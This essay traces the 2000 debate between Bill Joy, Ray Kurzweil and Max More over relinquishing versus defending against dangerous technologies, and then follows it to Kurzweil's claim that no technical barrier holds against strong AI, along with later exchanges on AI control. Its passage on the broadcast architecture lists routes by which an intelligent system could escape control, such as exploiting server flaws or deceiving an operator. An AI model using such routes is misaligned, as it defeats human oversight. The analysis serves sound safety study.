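# Why the case for defense over restraint had no clear answer for superintelligent AI

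## The 2000 debate and the case for defense

The *defense-first position* holds that people should develop dangerous technologies together with stronger protections against them, rather than give those technologies up. Its best-known statements date from 2000. That April, Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published *Why the future doesn't need us* in *Wired* magazine. He called for *relinquishment*, which means deliberately giving up a technology or a line of research. The inventor Ray Kurzweil and the philosopher Max More replied that relinquishment would fail and that safety lay in better defenses. They offered a fairly detailed argument about engineered germs and runaway nanomachines, but very little about machines more intelligent than their makers. In 2005 Kurzweil conceded that the defenses he recommended elsewhere would not work against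 such a machine.

Kurzweil uses *strong AI* to mean artificial intelligence that exceeds human intelligence. (Philosophers often use the phrase for a machine that really has a mind.) A *superintelligence* is a mind far more capable than any human in nearly every field, so a machine that somewhat outperformed its own designers would be strong AI but not yet a superintelligence. Writers in the 2000 debate rarely distinguished between the two.

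### What Joy feared and what he asked for

Joy compared genetics, nanotechnology and robotics (GNR) with the nuclear, biological and chemical weapons of the twentieth century. Nanotechnology in this debate means machinery built with molecular precision. The older weapons required rare materials, secret information or large-scale plants, so mostly states had them. Joy expected GNR to let small groups and individuals cause comparable destruction with knowledge alone. He also thought the new technologies posed a different kind of danger because they could self-replicate. A bomb explodes once, but a germ, nanomachine or robot that copies itself can keep spreading after whoever released it has lost control.

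Joy described a possible disaster for each technology. Genetics could produce a "White Plague", named after Frank Herbert's novel about a molecular biologist who releases a disease that kills selectively. Nanotechnology could produce *gray goo*, a mass of replicators that out-competes natural life and destroys the biosphere, and a laboratory accident might be enough to start it. In robotics, Joy expected computers by 2030 to be a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000. He thought this would make an intelligent robot possible, and that it would then be only a small step to a robot species that makes evolved copies of itself.

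Joy considered defense and rejected it. In his book *Engines of Creation*, the nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler had proposed a nanotechnological shield that would act as the biosphere's immune system. Joy objected that the shield could develop an autoimmune disease and attack the biosphere. He called genetics and robotics "too powerful to be shielded against in the time frame of interest". Even if someone could build shields against them, he added, the side effects of developing the shields would be at least as dangerous as the technologies.

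That left relinquishment, which Joy proposed to achieve "by limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". His models were the American decision to abandon biological weapons unilaterally and the 1972 and 1993 conventions on biological and chemical weapons. Verification would have to cover computer networks as well as laboratories, on an unprecedented scale, and scientists would need an ethical code and the courage to blow the whistle. Joy admitted that people would resist the loss of privacy. He never listed what to stop. He thought vitamin-enriched rice was probably a good thing, so he can't have meant all of genetic engineering, and he wrote of relinquishing "certain GNR technologies". Kurzweil and More nevertheless thought he wanted to halt whole fields, and they argued against that position in their replies.

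*Wired*'s readers were kinder to Joy. The July issue printed responses from 85 of them, and *Responses to Joy in Wired* (2000), a mailing-list post, noted with disappointment that most were favorable.

### The case against giving the technologies up

More replied on May 7, in the Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000). He led the institute, a transhumanist organization that promoted technology as a way to extend human life and abilities. In a press release later that month, *Extropy Institute responds to Bill Joy*, More (2000) counted Kurzweil among those joining his rebuttal. Kurzweil (2000) made much the same case in *Promise and Peril* that October.

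Kurzweil and More both thought that nobody could enforce a ban. Kurzweil argued that nanotechnology results from a trend toward miniaturization across all of technology, so there is no single project to cancel. Many groups with different aims pursue it, he said, and any that stop lose out to competitors. More noted that nuclear weapons have spread even though they are terrifying and relatively easy to detect. He asked how anyone would restrain every company, government and hidden group from work that also promises cures and wealth. In a letter reproduced in *Responses to Joy in Wired*, the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge argued that relinquishing anything is probably a bad idea if the enforcers have to keep the technology to enforce the ban.

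Joy had recognized much of this himself. He wrote that GNR technologies, unlike the bomb, do not divide clearly into commercial and military uses, and that verification gets harder the more forbidden work resembles legitimate work. This weakens his precedent of states renouncing germ weapons, because those states did not have to give up a large consumer market. The critics therefore had the stronger argument about whether a broad ban could be enforced. But they showed only that some people would evade a ban, and the ban may still slow development even if they do.

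The second complaint was that relinquishment would lead to deaths. Kurzweil asked whether anyone should tell millions of cancer patients that researchers were cancelling bioengineered treatments because somebody might one day misuse the same techniques. More compared relinquishment to Pascal's wager, the argument that belief in God is a good bet because it requires little sacrifice and may bring an infinite reward. Relinquishment would be a similarly good bet against extinction only if it also required little sacrifice and if it worked. He thought global relinquishment had practically no chance of success and would mean continued illness and death for billions of people.

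More went further and wrote that even if relinquishment did improve the odds of survival, it would not be the most ethical choice for people who value the unfettered search for knowledge. Someone who cares mainly about survival can accept his estimate of the harms and still reject this claim. Kurzweil's essay contains no similar argument.

The defense-first position itself rests on a different claim, that a ban would hinder responsible researchers more than dangerous ones. Kurzweil expected a ban to push research underground, where terrorists and other irresponsible practitioners would have a monopoly on the expertise. More called it unilateral disarmament and concluded that open societies should speed up their research. The nanotechnology researchers Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle later stated the argument most clearly, in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*. They argued that attempts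 to block research will fail and will mainly slow the responsible groups who would otherwise develop countermeasures.

This argument also assumes that countermeasures are possible. If they are not, slowing the people who would have built them makes no one less safe. Freitas had argued that countermeasures were feasible against self-replicating nanomachines, but anyone who applies the argument to a superintelligence has to argue separately that they would be feasible there too.

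Both men accepted some restraint. Kurzweil described his disagreement with Joy as one about *granularity*, meaning whether to relinquish whole fields, such as nanotechnology (*broad* relinquishment), or only specific dangerous designs (*fine-grained* relinquishment). He endorsed a guideline from Drexler's Foresight Institute against building machines that can replicate in a natural environment. He also favored Merkle's *broadcast architecture*, in which a replicator doesn't carry its copying instructions and must get them from a secure central server. Copying stops if the server stops sending them.

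Max More accepted such measures for those willing to adopt them, but expected careless or hostile developers to refuse. In his letter to *Wired*, Kurzweil claimed only that fine-grained relinquishment would give people time to develop defensive technologies. Both arguments therefore relied mainly on defenses for protection.

### How a technological immune system would work

A *technological immune system* is a standing defense that detects and destroys harmful replicators, modeled on the body's immune system and antivirus software. Kurzweil mentioned "immune" responses only briefly in 2000. He explained the idea more fully to a committee of the US House of Representatives in Kurzweil (2003), *Testimony of Ray Kurzweil on the Societal Implications of Nanotechnology*. In his example, *blue goo*, made of police nanobots (robots of molecular size), fights the harmful nanobots of gray goo. Sandberg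 (1997), in the mailing-list post *Re: goo hue*, had already defined blue goo as nanomachines that protect against destructive ones.

Suppose a gray-goo replicator gets loose. The defenders have to detect it early, because a doubling population does most of its damage at the end. If it doubles every hour, it is only about a thousandth of its full size ten hours before it gets there. To shrink the outbreak, the blue goo must then destroy replicators faster than the gray goo makes new ones. If it falls even slightly short, the outbreak keeps growing, only more slowly.

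Defenders must also deal with adaptation, because a hostile designer can study the defense and change the replicator. Kurzweil gave an example for the broadcast architecture. An attacker modifies the replicator so that it keeps its copying codes and passes them to the next generation. The defenders respond by requiring a memory too small to hold the full code, and the attacker enlarges the memory. Encrypted codes that expire are another possible safeguard, but people had easily broken similar protections on music files. Kurzweil concluded that any protection works only up to a certain level of sophistication, so defenders must keep improving to stay one or more steps ahead.

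Kurzweil's evidence that they could was the response to computer viruses. Programmers had built a largely effective "immune system" by answering each new virus as it appeared, without an overall plan. In 2000 he put the damage from viruses at much less than a tenth of one percent of the benefit of computers and networks, but gave no source for the figure.

There were also physical reasons for hope about gray goo. In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, Freitas (2000) worked out what would limit how fast replicators could eat the biosphere: their need for energy and particular chemical elements, the speed at which they can disperse, and the heat they give off. He thought the most important limit was people's determination and readiness to stop them.

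Kurzweil replied to Joy's autoimmune objection that people do get autoimmune diseases, but nobody would choose to live without an immune system, since a person without one would normally survive no more than a few weeks. That seems a fair reply if the shield really is less dangerous than going without one. Joy's worry about timing is harder to dismiss. Kurzweil's general answer was that defenses grow along with dangers, though he was less confident of this in biotechnology, where regulation slows people developing medicines but not terrorists.

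The defense depends on the threat being able to replicate but not think, while the defender can think. Neither Kurzweil nor More stated this condition in 2000. Gray goo doesn't notice that blue goo has arrived or work out what the defenders will try next. Any deliberate improvement to its design comes from a person, who is presumably no smarter than the defenders and has fewer colleagues. So the defenders could plausibly find the gray goo, understand it and get ahead of it. If the threat is smarter than the defenders, there is no longer any reason to expect them to stay ahead. Kurzweil came close to this problem when he remarked that nanobots could be more intelligent than protein-based organisms, but he did not pursue it.

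### What the texts of 2000 said about smarter machines

Joy wrote the most about the subject, though much of it was quotation. He reprinted a long passage by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, which he had found in a book by Kurzweil. Kaczynski imagined people letting machines make more and more decisions, until switching the machines off would amount to suicide. Joy also quoted the roboticist Hans Moravec, who expected robots in a completely free market to displace humans much as North American mammals had displaced the marsupials of South America. Neither scenario involves an attack that a shield could stop. Joy's own case against shields for robotics takes up two sentences, which also cover genetic engineering. He did not argue that a robot would defeat a shield by outthinking its builders.

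More wrote about 400 words on superintelligent AI, in one clause and three paragraphs. In the clause, which ends a list of defenses worth pursuing, he asked for more thought about "means of limiting runaway independent superintelligent AI". In the paragraphs, he ranked runaway AI with nanotechnology as a far greater danger than genetic engineering, though he also said the prospect of AI seemed to recede with every step forward. He claimed that transhumanist thinkers had already addressed the danger, but named none who had proposed a safeguard. He recommended "preventative measures against rogue AIs" without describing any. In much of the rest, he argued for absorbing the machines' abilities into ourselves, as Kurzweil foresaw. He complained that Joy never discussed that possibility, but Joy had discussed it and doubted that our humanity would survive it.

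In *Promise and Peril*, an essay of roughly 2,000 words, Kurzweil spent two sentences on superintelligent AI, as part of his summary of Joy's fears. He predicted robots whose intelligence would rival and ultimately exceed our own. He then asked "who's to say that we can count on them to remain reliably friendly" to humans, but did not answer. The safeguards he went on to list, from the broadcast architecture to regulators and police surveillance, deal with replicators and with people who might misuse technology. Three years later, before Congress, he repeated the two sentences almost word for word and again did not answer the question.

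Other futurists were by then discussing how little time there might be to find an answer. A *hard takeoff* is a very fast rise from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, driven by the AI improving itself. In *Re: Transhumanist Definitions* (2001), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, put the time at hours or weeks rather than months or decades. He reasoned that an AI could quickly absorb enormous amounts of computing power and rewrite its own source code, and that its basic components would run at two billion cycles a second, compared with about 200 for a neuron. That ten-million-fold difference is between components, not whole minds, so it makes a hard takeoff conceivable but doesn't show that one is likely. However, an immune system that works like antivirus software improves by responding to attacks after they happen, and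 in a hard takeoff the defenders might have only hours to respond to the first.

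## Kurzweil's defense program and its exception for strong AI

Kurzweil returned to his unanswered question about friendly robots in *The Singularity Is Near*, his 2005 book about accelerating technological change. Its chapter on the promise and peril of GNR ends with a program of defense that includes specific proposals for genetics and nanotechnology. Kurzweil wrote that nothing of the kind would work against strong AI, and he relied instead on the hope that machines would take on the values of the society that built them.

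### The program for germs and nanomachines

Kurzweil counted the worst GNR disasters among what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls *existential risks*, meaning risks that would end intelligent life that originated on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. He agreed with Bostrom that the usual engineering method of learning from accidents doesn't work for these risks. The first accident may leave nobody to learn from it, so people would have to prepare defenses before the danger arrived.

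That fits poorly with his favorite evidence. Programmers improved their defenses against computer viruses by responding to one attack after another, and Kurzweil expected defenses against nanobots to develop the same way, even if nobody planned them. But improving a defense only after each attack is trial and error. The program makes more sense if we set aside the virus analogy and look at what he wanted people to do in advance.

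Kurzweil's most urgent request was for Congress to invest tens of billions of dollars a year in defensive technologies, which was less than one percent of gross domestic product. He wanted most of the money to go first to antiviral medicine, which he had told Congress in 2003 needed a much higher priority. He favored broad treatments because there would be no time to develop a separate drug for each new germ. His example was RNA interference, which blocks the expression of genes that a virus relies on. He also wanted a worldwide program of random, confidential blood tests to detect unknown pathogens, faster approval of new medicines, and a stronger World Health Organization. He accepted that scientists might sometimes need a short moratorium, like the ten-month pause in gene splicing in the 1970s that led to the safety guidelines of the Asilomar conference.

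The 2003 SARS outbreak gave Kurzweil some encouragement. Researchers sequenced the virus within 31 days, which soon led to a test, and quarantine and face masks did much to contain the outbreak. He conceded that an engineered germ could be harder to contain. SARS did not spread easily through the air, most patients survived it, and it did not appear to be engineered.

Kurzweil estimated how little time defenders might have against self-replicating nanobots. He assumed that the Earth's living matter contains about 10⁴⁵ carbon atoms and a nanobot about 10⁶, so consuming all of it would take some 10³⁹ nanobots, which a single nanobot could produce in about 130 doublings. Freitas had estimated that each doubling would take at least 100 seconds, which puts the total at a minimum of roughly three and a half hours. Errors in the atom counts would change this little, since a factor of a thousand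 adds or removes only about ten doublings. Kurzweil thought the destruction would take weeks to circle the globe, however, because nanobots are too small to travel fast.

A patient attacker could get around that delay. In Kurzweil's worst case, the nanobots spread quietly for several weeks, using only one carbon atom in every thousand trillion. Then they start multiplying in place all over the world, and need only about fifty doublings, or some ninety minutes. That is too little time to design a defense from scratch, so Kurzweil wanted sentinels already in place that could detect even a very thin scatter of replicators.

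Kurzweil and Freitas disagreed about whether the sentinels would need to copy themselves. Freitas thought it would be enough to place nanofactories around the world in advance and have them make defenders that cannot replicate. Kurzweil agreed for the early stages, but expected that the defenders would eventually have to replicate on the spot to keep up. A planet seeded with self-replicating defenders looks much like a planet in the quiet phase of the attack. Kurzweil raised this problem himself in one of the book's imaginary conversations, where Charles Darwin asks about a hacker who changes the defenders' software and the character Ray replies only that people will have to be careful.

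The rest of the nanotechnology program came from the Foresight Institute. Besides its rule against replicators that can copy themselves in nature, the institute asked designers to make replicating systems traceable, discourage evolution inside them, and share manufacturing technology only with responsible people who had accepted its guidelines. It also suggested that replication should require materials not found in nature. Kurzweil thought these rules would probably prevent accidents, but expected that a determined opponent could defeat each of them.

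### Why strong AI is the exception

Kurzweil stated the exception for strong AI several times in the chapter, but he did not always make the same claim. Early on he wrote that intelligence is "inherently impossible to control", so the methods for controlling nanotechnology would not work on it. Taken literally, this is too strong, because prisons and laws restrain intelligent people. He presumably meant that nobody can control an intelligence greater than their own.

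On page 420 Kurzweil wrote that there would be "no absolute protection against strong AI". That is a much more modest claim, since imperfect protection can be well worth having. It also doesn't set AI apart from the other dangers. He had already written that people could not have "complete assurance" in any strategy they devised against existential risks, and he still wanted to spend tens of billions of dollars a year on defense.

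Kurzweil made an exception for strong AI at the end of the program, on page 424. He wrote that the measures he had listed would be inadequate against "pathological" strong AI, and that "there is no purely technical strategy that is workable in this area". He reasoned that a greater intelligence will always find a way around measures devised by a lesser one. He thought the best people could do was to foster liberty, tolerance, and respect for knowledge and diversity in their own society. He relied on market acceptance and the merger of people with machines to carry those values into AI, and acknowledged that this was vague.

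He explained the reasoning more simply in Kurzweil (2006), the printed version of a July 2005 lecture in Vermont at a workshop held by the transhumanist organization Terasem. He argued that each technology can guard against the one before it. Nanobots can protect people from engineered viruses, and intelligent machines can protect them from rogue nanobots. He explained this with a general rule: "the solution has to be more intelligent than the challenge". He then asked what would protect people from a rogue intelligence greater than their own. He had no further technology to name, so he again recommended openness, democracy and the free exchange of information, and told his audience that this was not foolproof.

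Kurzweil expected strong AI to keep the defenses against nanotechnology ahead of the threats. In the book's imaginary conversation, Ray gives this as the good news about strong AI. Ned Ludd replies, "Assuming it's on our side," and Ray answers, "Indeed." The exception for strong AI therefore extends to the nanotechnology program, which in the long run also depends on friendly AI. If the AI were not friendly, people would lose their defense against gray goo as well.

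The exception for strong AI also weakens Kurzweil's case against relinquishment. He had argued that a ban would mainly slow the responsible people who would otherwise develop countermeasures. If no technical countermeasure to strong AI is possible, a ban on strong AI can't delay one. Kurzweil still had his other objections, which were that only a worldwide totalitarian system could stop the technology, that even this would probably fail, and that people would lose enormous benefits. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) starts from almost the same concession, that no human institution can reliably control superintelligence, and concludes that people should refrain from building it. Someone choosing between these two positions has to decide whether restraint is enforceable and what people would lose by it, because the promise of better defenses, which was central to the argument in 2000, no longer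 helps to settle the question.

### The broadcast architecture against an intelligent replicator

Merkle's broadcast architecture, Kurzweil's own example, best shows what difference intelligence makes. Its replicators need copying instructions from a central server, so the operators can end an outbreak by stopping the transmission. A mindless replicator won't look for another source, so only a human attacker can get around the system, by redesigning the replicator.

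Suppose the replicators can think as well as a good engineer, perhaps as a network, since a single nanobot is probably too small to hold much of a mind. They could record the instructions as they arrive and piece them together later, or take another replicator apart and work out how to build it. They could also find a flaw in the server's software and send themselves the instructions they need, or persuade an operator that a hospital will lose patients if the transmissions stop. The defenders would have to anticipate all these routes, and others they may not be clever enough to imagine. The cycle of redesign and response would also speed up, because the replicators could change their own plans without waiting for a human attacker.

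Kurzweil did not list any such routes. He wrote that intelligent entities "by definition" have the cleverness to overcome these barriers easily. That goes too far, because an entity also needs the means to carry out its plans. A nanobot with no spare memory, no sensors and no transmitter would stay stuck however well it reasoned. But people who build strong AI will want it to be useful, so they'll give it memory, a connection to other machines and a way to talk to people, and most of the routes above need only those.

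### The argument and the gap in it

Kurzweil's reasoning on page 424 can go into four steps:

1. Strong AI will be more intelligent than the people who design protections against it.
2. A greater intelligence always finds a way around measures that a lesser intelligence has designed.
3. So no barrier that people design will hold against strong AI.
4. So no purely technical strategy will work against strong AI.

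Step 1 follows from what Kurzweil means by strong AI, at least if people design the protections without help. Step 2 is the main premise. Steps 1 and 2 together imply step 3, but step 4 follows from step 3 only with the further premise, which Kurzweil never stated, that every technical strategy consists of putting up barriers.

Designers can build barriers to stop a machine from doing what it would otherwise do, but they can also influence what it tries to do in the first place. A machine looks for a way around a barrier because it wants something on the other side. Without that desire, its skill at getting around barriers is no threat. Kurzweil's own lecture allowed for this possibility. He said that people can do little about a system that is more intelligent than they are *and* "bent on your destruction", and only the first of these conditions follows from the system being strong AI.

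Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, made this objection within weeks of the book's publication. In *Review of The Singularity is Near by Ray Kurzweil* (Hibbard, 2005), he quoted the sentence from page 424 and replied that it is untrue if the strategy is to "design greater intelligence to not want to circumvent protective measures". His reply shows that the argument is invalid as it stands.

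Kurzweil could try to rescue his argument by counting the machine's goals as one more measure that a lesser intelligence designed and a greater one will get around. But the machine would need a motive to get around it. If the designers succeed in giving the machine the goal of respecting its limits, it has no reason to use its intelligence against those limits. If they make a mistake, it may have one, and then the problem Kurzweil described still applies in full. Hibbard's strategy therefore requires the designers to get the goals right. The objection alone shows that Kurzweil had not ruled this out, but not that anyone can do it.

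Kurzweil cited Yudkowsky's proposals for an AI that would stay friendly while it rewrote its own design, and called them useful for discussion. He set them aside because he considered it "infeasible today" to devise strategies that would "absolutely ensure" human ethics in a future AI. No part of his program for germs or nanobots offered an absolute guarantee either. He recommended antiviral research because it would improve people's chances, and he could have recommended research on machine goals for the same reason.

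Kurzweil and Hibbard were closer than their exchange suggests, because both relied on AI's values. Kurzweil hoped that AI would reflect liberal values and expected it to absorb them from society, while Hibbard wanted engineers to design its values. Hibbard accepted that some people would build AIs with other values. He proposed using AIs that comply with regulation to help detect and eliminate those that don't, and compared this to Kurzweil's own prescription for genetics and nanotechnology.

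Hibbard also found it "puzzling" that Kurzweil's description of the dangers, on pages 397 to 400, includes scenarios for genetic engineering and nanobots but none for AI. The complaint is fair, because elsewhere in the chapter Kurzweil called unfriendly AI an even more compelling existential risk than malevolent nanobots, yet the subsection on protection from it has only about 250 words. For gray goo, he had estimated the number of copies, the doubling time and the speed of spread, and used those estimates to work out what kind of defense was needed. He never described what a hostile AI would do first, what it would need, or how soon anyone might notice. Without such a scenario, it is hard to tell which defenses would fail and which might at least delay the AI.

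### Does the greater intelligence always find a way?

Kurzweil offered little support for his main premise. In the lecture he argued from history that the civilization with the more sophisticated technology has generally prevailed. A general tendency can't establish his premise, which is about every barrier and fails if even one holds.

Some defensive advantages do hold, and they don't depend on the defender being clever. Checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. Few people could quickly find two whole numbers greater than one whose product is 8,051, but a schoolchild can confirm that 83 times 97 is correct. The same is true of formal proofs. Every line is either an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a fixed rule, so a very simple program can check a proof that no mathematician alive could have found. If a superintelligence submitted a subtle but false proof, the program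 would reject it at the first line that broke a rule. The weaker party can therefore check the answer without trusting the stronger one or understanding how it found the answer.

Encryption is another example. Suppose someone encrypts a file with a 256-bit key, which is a string of 256 ones and zeros. There are 2²⁵⁶ such strings, or about 10⁷⁷. If the cipher has no weakness, an attacker can only try one key after another. A machine that tried a billion billion keys a second would need about 10⁵¹ years on average to find the right one, however intelligent the attacker was.

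Both examples have conditions. A proof checker may contain a bug, and it can only confirm the statement that somebody has written down. People can state exactly what it means for a program to sort a list, but nobody has an equally exact statement of what it means for a machine to do no harm. Nobody has proved that the ciphers in everyday use are free of shortcuts, and a superior mathematician might find one. Intelligence could therefore still matter, but only if there is a flaw to find, and that condition makes the premise false as Kurzweil worded it.

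However, an attacker rarely has to break the strongest part of a defense. The owner of the encrypted file has to keep the key somewhere and will eventually open the file on a screen. The attacker can steal the key, read the screen, bribe an assistant or impersonate a colleague. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, borrows a joke about this from the computer scientist James Mickens. Mickens wrote that good passwords are fine against ordinary criminals, but that the Israeli intelligence service Mossad is not intimidated by web encryption and, if it wants someone's data, will replace his cellphone with a piece of uranium shaped like a cellphone.

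Encryption protects a message from anyone who has only the encrypted text, but it doesn't protect the people and buildings around the message. A proof checker has a similar limit. A machine that can't get a false proof past the checker may try to change what the engineers ask it to verify, or offer them a product so useful that they skip the check.

A more careful version of the premise would be that defenders must block every route the attacker can reach, and that a more intelligent attacker will probably know of routes they have missed. This is still a serious reason not to rely entirely on barriers, but it doesn't show that every barrier will fail. The result depends on how much the attacker can reach. An AI that can only send a proof to a checker has far fewer routes than one that runs a company's computers.

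### Limiting power instead of intelligence

In April 2025 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor built a general case on that last point in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They argued that people who worry about superintelligence should focus on power rather than intelligence, and defined power as the ability to modify one's environment. Modern humans differ very little biologically from their distant ancestors, but they can alter the planet's climate because they have better knowledge and tools. Kurzweil's historical argument supports this view better than his own, because the civilizations that prevailed did so with superior technology, and he gave no evidence that their members were more intelligent.

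Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely. In their account, the danger is that capable systems gain great power and people then lose control of them. Those who expect superintelligence doubt that anyone can keep such systems from gaining power, so they concentrate on *alignment*, the attempt to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers or users intend. Narayanan and Kapoor would instead concentrate on limiting that power. They were skeptical of relying on alignment, though not opposed to it.

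Narayanan and Kapoor also attacked the first step of Kurzweil's argument. They saw no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people acting with the help of AI. If they are right, the designers of a barrier are not less intelligent than the machine it must contain, because they can use AI to design and test it. Narayanan and Kapoor supported this view with predictions about two skills that an escaping machine might need. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams using simple software, at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The prediction about persuasion is important for any safeguard with a human operator. They discounted experiments in which people gave up a small bonus to charity, since people often give to charity anyway, and such tests may show little about whether an AI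 could persuade someone to do something dangerous.

Their practical proposals come mostly from existing engineering. Under the principle of least privilege, a system gets access only to what its task requires. Circuit breakers halt it when it crosses a safety threshold, and designers make its actions reversible where they can. Formal verification applies proof checking to software, and programmers already use it on AI-generated code. Simpler and more reliable AI systems can oversee more capable ones. These measures all reduce the number of routes open to a machine, so they suit the careful version of Kurzweil's premise better than a single strong barrier would.

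Narayanan and Kapoor argued for *resilience*, a society's capacity to deal with harm. Their example was phishing, in which criminals send deceptive emails to steal passwords. An AI model asked to write a persuasive email can't determine whether a marketer or a criminal will send it. So they placed the main defense outside the model, in email filters, safer browsers and operating systems, and training for users. These defenses don't depend on the attacker's motives, so they work equally well against a person or a misaligned machine.

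Narayanan and Kapoor's position is much the same as the defense-first position of 2000. They warned that restrictions on AI could backfire, since defenders would lose useful tools while determined adversaries trained their own. Freitas and Merkle had made nearly the same argument about bans on nanotechnology research. But Kurzweil made an exception for strong AI, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor thought AI would remain the kind of technology that needs no exception.

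The AI Futures Project wrote its essay as a reply to them. It expected AI to begin improving itself within two to ten years, with results that would overturn most claims about what AI can't do. To address the meaning of intelligence, it drew a comparison to size. Size can be measured in many ways, so people could argue over whether a long, thin snake is larger than a human, but a jumbo jet is still larger than a human. Likewise, it may be hard to rank people by intelligence, yet a machine and a person could differ so much that the choice of measure wouldn't matter. The group also saw no reason why forecasting skill should be limited to the level humans have reached so far. Forecasting had improved within a generation as researchers identified exceptional forecasters, put them in teams and gave them better software, so anyone who had announced the limit in 1980 would have set it too low.

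The two sides disagreed less about control. The AI Futures Project agreed that monitoring and access limits are important while AI is close to human level, because they give people time to find something better. It doubted that they would keep working afterwards. Ordinary computer security assumes that defenders know for certain that some people are on their side, that attackers have limited resources, and that no attacker can escape or transform the legal order. A hostile superintelligence might violate all three assumptions. Intelligence agencies can't make these assumptions either, so they work hard to ensure that their own agents are loyal. The group concluded, restating Hibbard's objection as practical advice, that it is better not to have Mossad as an enemy than to rely on encryption against it.

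Narayanan and Kapoor have the stronger argument about a machine's means to act, because intelligence alone does not give it access to anything and engineers can decide how much access it has. Their claim about people acting with the help of AI is harder to accept because it assumes the help is honest. Ned Ludd's remark applies to them here as much as it did to Kurzweil. They conceded that in chess a human working with a machine can hardly do better than defer to it. If that became true of security, the people would add nothing, and the defense would be as trustworthy as the AI that supplied it.

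*AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 forum post, disputes the comparison of AI with past technologies but accepts that their policy conclusions may be correct. It argues that because AI is not normal, the United States and its allies must not slow their defenses while adversaries speed up their attacks. The adversaries in that argument are other people with AI, so it does not address the case in which the AI itself is the adversary.

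Narayanan and Kapoor did consider that case when they sorted their policies. Most of their recommendations would be useful whatever AI turns out to be, including research on risks, early warning systems and protection for whistleblowers. They admitted that a few measures might make a superintelligent AI harder to control, such as promoting competition through open releases of AI models. They advised governments to pursue even these, but cautiously, and to become better prepared to change course if AI develops differently. This advice depends on governments getting the warning early enough and being able to reverse what they have done. The release of an open model is hard to reverse because nobody can recall the copies that other people have downloaded.

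## Merging people with machines

Kurzweil thought no barrier would hold against strong AI, so he looked for reasons why people might not need one. One was *merger*, the joining of human minds with machine intelligence. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) predicted that strong AI would be embedded in people's bodies and brains, and would therefore "reflect our values because it will be us". The defenses he had discussed were all meant to stop an adversary, and there may be no adversary if people and superintelligent machines become the same beings.

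### How people were supposed to become the machines

Kurzweil expected the merger to begin with reverse engineering the brain. Researchers would scan the brain in ever finer detail, work out how each of its several hundred regions processes information, and reproduce those methods in software. They already had models of about two dozen regions, and he thought they would understand the rest within two decades. An AI built this way would think by the same methods as a person.

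From about 2030, billions of nanobots would connect the two kinds of intelligence by traveling through the bloodstream into the brain's capillaries and exchanging signals with nearby neurons. Kurzweil cited "neuron transistors" from the Max Planck Institute, which can detect, trigger or prevent the firing of a nearby neuron without touching it, as evidence that this was possible. The nanobots would also communicate with one another, so they could link neurons that have no natural connection and let a brain draw on machine intelligence directly.

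After that, only the machine part would grow. Kurzweil estimated the combined capacity of all human brains at about 10²⁶ calculations a second and thought that even genetic engineering would barely change it. He expected the machine intelligence in people's brains to double in power at least once a year, so that it would do most of their thinking by the end of the 2030s. In one of the book's imaginary conversations, Molly, a woman from 2004, asks George, a machine from 2048, whether machines have knowledge separate from human knowledge. George answers, "We like to think of it as one civilization."

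Kurzweil was still making this argument around 2017, in an interview published as the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Future of Artificial Intelligence and its Impact on Society*. He said AI was one more tool that people make to extend their reach, "not an alien invasion of intelligent machines from Mars". He thought phones were already "brain extenders", and that the distinction between devices inside and outside the body was arbitrary.

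The distinction may be arbitrary for judging whether a device makes its owner more capable, but it matters a good deal for safety, because people can use a device every day without influencing what its software is designed to do. Kurzweil also used "us" very broadly, counting all nonbiological intelligence as human because it comes from human civilization. By that definition, a separate AI that killed everyone would be human too. His argument offers protection only if a machine must share a mind with someone who cares about other people to count as "us."

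### Earlier versions of the idea

Vernor Vinge discussed merger in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper he presented at a NASA-organized symposium in 1993. In what he called *intelligence amplification*, computers would make their users increasingly capable, until a person and a machine working together exceeded human intelligence. Vinge thought this would probably be easier than building a superhuman AI on its own. He hoped it would also be safer, but he ended up unsure. He wrote that amplified individuals might become a sinister elite. He also thought a mind built from scratch might be kinder than one that started out human, because people evolved to see competition as deadly.

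The physicist Stephen Hawking brought a similar idea to newspaper readers in September 2001. He told the German magazine *Focus* that computers were doubling their performance every 18 months and might develop intelligence and take over. The press paid most attention to his suggestion that people improve themselves through genetic engineering, but he also recommended connecting brains to computers. *Hawking misquoted on computers taking over*, an online post from that month, gives his words in English as "We urgently need to develop direct connections to the brain". Kurzweil (2001), in *Response to Stephen Hawking*, quoted a press version of the same proposal on September 5, in which artificial brains would contribute to human intelligence "rather than opposing it".

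The Independent reported that Hawking wanted to keep computers "tools under human control". Kurzweil's hope was different, because a tool is separate from the person who controls it and he expected people and machines to stop being separate.

Max More complained in 2000 that Joy had neglected the merging of people with machines. Two years later, in *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity* (More and Kurzweil, 2002), he and Kurzweil discussed the *Singularity*, a coming period in which technology changes human life so quickly and deeply that people today can hardly imagine the result. More described one version in which superintelligent AI races ahead and humans have no guaranteed place. He thought a "surge" was more likely, in which people themselves become more than human in stages. He took two possible routes to this from Vinge's paper. Large networks of computers and their users might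 "wake up", or the connections between people and computers might become steadily more intimate.

More called his forecast of merger tentative and said that a single runaway AI was "entirely possible". Forecasting merger does not prevent a laboratory from building an AI that is not connected to anyone. Kurzweil needed more than a forecast because he was relying on merger to make strong AI safe.

### How much of a merged mind stays human

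Suppose a merged person starts with biological and machine parts of equal power. The biological part stays the same and the machine part doubles every year, as Kurzweil expected. After *n* years, the biological share of the total power is 1/(1 + 2ⁿ). That is a third after one year, about 0.1 percent after ten, and about one part in a million after twenty.

The biological part of a merged system could supply little of the computing power and still have much of the control, just as the person steering a cargo ship supplies almost none of the force that moves it. The biological part might choose the goals and leave the machine part to work out how to achieve them.

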